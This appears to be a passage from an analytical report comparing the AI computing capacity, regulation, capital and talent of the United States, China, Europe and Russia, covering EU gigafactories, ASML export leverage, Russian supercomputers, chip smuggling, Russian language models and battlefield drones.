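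So far, the EU has committed only €1 billion of the €10 billion in public money that Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) described as on offer. Another €4 billion depends on a post-2027 budget that the EU has yet to adopt. Member states have to at least match what the EU pays. Open Future explains that the EU and the states promise to buy computing time once a site is running rather than pay for construction, so the companies have to finance the building first.

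The EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. At that maximum rate, €1 billion goes with

€1 billion / 0.17 ≈ €5.9 billion

of equipment, enough for one or two full sites. The Commission estimates that each site needs at least €4 billion to €5 billion. Even that may be too little, because at Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 for a B300, 100,000 chips alone cost about €3.5 billion.

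Progress has been slow. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reported that bids were due on 12 November and that German investors interested in the Portuguese site worried about bureaucracy. By late October no bids had arrived, and the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Two weeks later the organisers postponed one of the tender's two lots again, to 4 February 2027, to give member states time to commit money. Having no bids three weeks before a deadline isn't alarming in itself, since bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days. Companies have shown interest. Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, describes a group including Nokia and Telia that wants to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia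 and Sweden.

If all seven sites open with 100,000 Blackwells each, they will have 1.75 million H100-equivalents, about what OpenAI alone already has. Nvidia makes 13 times that much in a year. The chips will be American, and some of the biggest customers may be too. The tender allows large foreign cloud companies to be "anchor customers", and its conditions on European control may not cover the services these companies sell from a gigafactory. Open Future considers this a contradiction in a project meant to reduce Europe's dependence. Admitting these companies is probably also the quickest way to get the chips used, because Mistral and a few public laboratories can't use all 700,000.

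### ASML's machines as leverage

Europe has more bargaining power over chipmaking than over AI itself. TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and Intel all need ASML's EUV machines, and ASML delivers only about 50 a year, at roughly €200 million each. If deliveries stopped, existing factories would keep working, but they could hardly expand, and they would soon lack ASML's spare parts and engineers.

The Dutch government decides on ASML's export licences. An EU regulation from 2021 sets a common list of controlled goods, but national authorities apply it, and a member state may add its own controls for reasons of public security, as the Netherlands did in 2023. The Commission cannot grant or refuse a licence. Its nearest equivalent power is the anti-coercion instrument, a law in force since December 2023 that lets the EU restrict exports to a country that puts economic pressure on it. A qualified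 majority of member states must support its use.

The United States also has some control over sales of EUV machines, because an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes their light sources, which are subject to American export rules. The mirrors and lasers come from the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf, so the German government would have a say as well. The Dutch government can block a sale on its own, but it can't be sure a sale will go ahead if the United States objects.

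A smaller case illustrates the risks of using such power. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in Nijmegen. China then blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes there, and carmakers warned that production would stop within weeks. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. Cutting the United States off from EUV machines would be far more dangerous for Europe, because fewer machines for TSMC would eventually mean fewer Nvidia chips for Europeans too. ASML is therefore more useful to Europe as a way to deter Washington from cutting it off than as something Europe could actually withhold.

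### Russia's known computers

Russian companies have disclosed very little about their AI hardware since 2022. Before that, they entered their machines in the international supercomputer ranking. Sber, a majority state-owned bank, counts as a state source here, while Yandex is private.

| Machine | Owner | State source? | Nvidia chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis (2021) | Yandex | No | 1,592 A100s | 502 |
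| Lyapunov | Yandex | No | 1,096 A100s | 346 |
| Galushkin | Yandex | No | 1,088 A100s | 343 |
| Christofari Neo | Sber | Yes | 792 A100s | 250 |
| Christofari (2019) | Sber | Yes | 1,200 V100s | 152 |
| Total | | | | About 1,600 |

Mistral's site near Paris has more than 20 times this total.

In its AI strategy, the Russian government put the country's computing power at 0.073 exaflops in 2022 and set a target of 1 exaflop for 2030. The 2022 figure is almost exactly the combined score of Russia's seven entries in that year's ranking. The ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic, so these figures aren't comparable with China's, which are 16-bit. Chervonenkis scored 0.0215 exaflops, so reaching the target would take 47 such machines, or about 23,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than Mistral alone already has.

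### Chips through third countries

Russia has imported more chips than the table contains. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian pharmaceutical company, had shipped 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers to Russia between April and August of that year, for about $300 million. Each holds eight Nvidia H100s or similar AMD chips, which makes

1,111 × 8 = 8,888

chips, more than five times everything in the table. The United States put sanctions on the company that October. A single trader could thus multiply Russia's known computing power within months, and other routes may still be unknown. Even ten deliveries of this size would give Russia less than a tenth of what ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent abroad.

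The sanctions have raised the price of ordinary chips for Russia more than they have reduced the supply. The Kyiv School of Economics, which supports stricter sanctions, found that in the first ten months of 2023 Russia's imports of goods it needs for weapons were only 10% below their level before the restrictions. US officials said that about 90% of Russia's microelectronics came from China that year. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese prices for export-controlled goods rose by 87% for Russia between 2021 and 2024, but by only 9% for other countries.

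Russia can't replace these imports. TSMC made Russia's best domestically designed processors, Baikal and Elbrus, until it stopped in February 2022. The leading Russian chipmaker, Mikron, makes chips at about 90 nanometres, a technology from the early 2000s. In 2024 a state official announced the country's first domestic lithography machine, for 350-nanometre chips, which were state of the art in the mid-1990s. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, said in 2023 that AI processors were the hardest hardware for Russia to replace.

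China is unlikely to solve Russia's shortage of AI chips. Huawei can't make enough Ascend chips for Chinese laboratories, and Chinese banks and companies risk American sanctions if they supply Russia openly.

### Models from Sber and Yandex

In November 2025 Sber released the weights of GigaChat Ultra, which has 702 billion parameters and uses 36 billion per token. Both numbers and the design are very close to DeepSeek V3's. Sber says it trained the model from scratch. If it used about 15 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did, the training took 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Sber's two disclosed machines would have needed more than eight months for that, so Sber presumably has other chips that it has not disclosed.

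Yandex said that it started training YandexGPT 5 Pro, its February 2025 model, from the published weights of Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. T-Bank, another large Russian bank, also builds its models on Qwen. This saves most of the cost of pre-training, which makes sense for a company with few chips, but it also means that Russian developers can improve only as fast as Chinese ones publish new models. If Chinese laboratories stopped releasing weights, Russian companies could keep using the old ones but would have to pre-train new models themselves.

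President Putin seems to accept this dependence. At the end of 2024 he ordered the government and Sber to work with China on AI. But his digital ministry's draft law would allow restrictions on foreign models. If officials applied them strictly to models derived from Chinese ones, few Russian products would remain.

Sber publicised GigaChat 2 Max's first place on MERA, a set of tests in Russian. But an association of Russian AI companies that includes Sber runs MERA, so the ranking is poor evidence of how the model compares with foreign ones. Sber's models are still useful in Russia because they handle the language well, run inside the country and comply with its censorship laws.

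### Specialists who left

Russia trains many good mathematicians and programmers, but many have left. In December 2022 the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the total, had left that year and not returned, and that 80% of them still worked for Russian companies. Both are government figures, and the second may be too optimistic. An industry association had counted 50,000 to 70,000 departures in the first month of the war alone.

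Yandex split in two in 2024, when its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business for about $5 billion, at a large discount required by Russian rules. The parent kept a few foreign projects and some 1,300 employees, renamed itself Nebius, and now rents out AI chips from its base in Amsterdam. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to buy $17.4 billion of computing from Nebius over five years, more than three times the sale price of the Russian business. Nebius has the same founder as Yandex and many of the same engineers. Their success abroad suggests that Russia was short of chips, customers and capital more than of skill, although Nebius was also lucky to enter the market during a boom.

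Those who stayed face very expensive credit. The central bank raised its interest rate to 21% in October 2024. The war also diverts engineers and money, and foreign venture capital has gone.

### AI on the battlefield

Russia's most advanced use of AI may be in its war against Ukraine, where shortages of large chips hardly matter. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can look for targets by itself. It contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots, on a Chinese circuit board. Ukrainian officials have an interest in publicising Western parts in Russian weapons, but they showed photographs of the components.

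A Jetson Orin does only a few per cent as many calculations per second as an H100. Its total processing performance (TPP) is far below any of the American thresholds for China, so the rules that keep large AI chips out of China would not stop it. Only the near-total embargo on Russia covers it, but a part the size of a bank card is much easier to smuggle than a server.

Automatic guidance helps because radio jamming usually breaks a pilot's link in the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported that Ukrainian drones with such guidance hit their targets 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 10% to 20% under manual control. These figures come from people who make and use the drones, and no equally good figures exist for the Russian side. Russia also counters jamming without AI, by controlling drones through a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind them. Most drones on both sides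 still have human pilots.

Russia can be years behind in language models and still be dangerous in military AI, because it has large amounts of combat footage to train on and its engineers find out within weeks whether a change works. For military work that needs large models, it depends mostly on weights that others publish.

### Four powers, four factors

| | United States | China | Europe | Russia |
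|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip access | Best, about 14 million H100-equivalents | Restricted, about 2.8 million including smuggled and rented chips | Open, but probably under 1.75 million | Almost none legally, 1,600 disclosed and at least several thousand smuggled |
| Strictness of AI rules | Light, with some state laws and sudden federal action | Strict for public services | Strict, with the most detailed safety duties | Light, but under harsh censorship laws |
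| Capital | $285.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025 | $12.4 billion, plus state funds | Scarce for large rounds, the record being €3 billion | Very scarce since 2022 |
| Talent | Attracts the most from abroad | Large domestic supply, more of it staying | Good universities, with losses to the United States | Well trained, with heavy emigration |
| Result | Holds the frontier | Months behind | Close to China's open-weight models, by Mistral's own account | Partly builds on Chinese models, with no comparable scores |

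Russia has light rules and Europe has access to chips, but neither was enough on its own to produce a frontier model, unless Google DeepMind counts as European. China has come close to producing one despite its strict rules.

Prewar Russia is a useful fifth case because until February 2022 its companies could legally buy Nvidia's best chips, were lightly regulated and had most of their specialists. Yandex trained YaLM, a model with 100 billion parameters, on 800 A100s in 65 days and released it in June 2022. OpenAI had presented GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, two years earlier. Russia was therefore already behind before the sanctions, which have surely made its position worse.

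It is much harder to say how much each factor contributes. Suppose a country's result depends on the four factors in the simplest possible way:

result = a + b × chips + c × strictness + d × capital + e × talent

This equation has five unknown numbers, and we have only four countries to estimate them from, so countless combinations fit all four exactly. In some, strict rules do great harm (c is large and negative), while in others they do none and capital explains the whole difference between Europe and the United States.

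The factors also influence each other. Investors pay for chips, and a good supply of chips attracts researchers, so Europe's thin capital market and its small stock of chips are partly the same problem. In Russia, the invasion of Ukraine led to the chip embargo, the emigration and the loss of foreign capital within a few months, which makes it impossible to separate their effects by comparison.

Britain and Japan provide evidence against the idea that the AI Act is what keeps Europe from the frontier. Britain has open access to chips and no general AI law, but its one frontier laboratory belongs to Google. Japan has plenty of capital and chips, and its 2025 AI law contains no penalties, but it has no frontier developer. These comparisons don't show how much the Act harms smaller European companies, because they cover only frontier laboratories.
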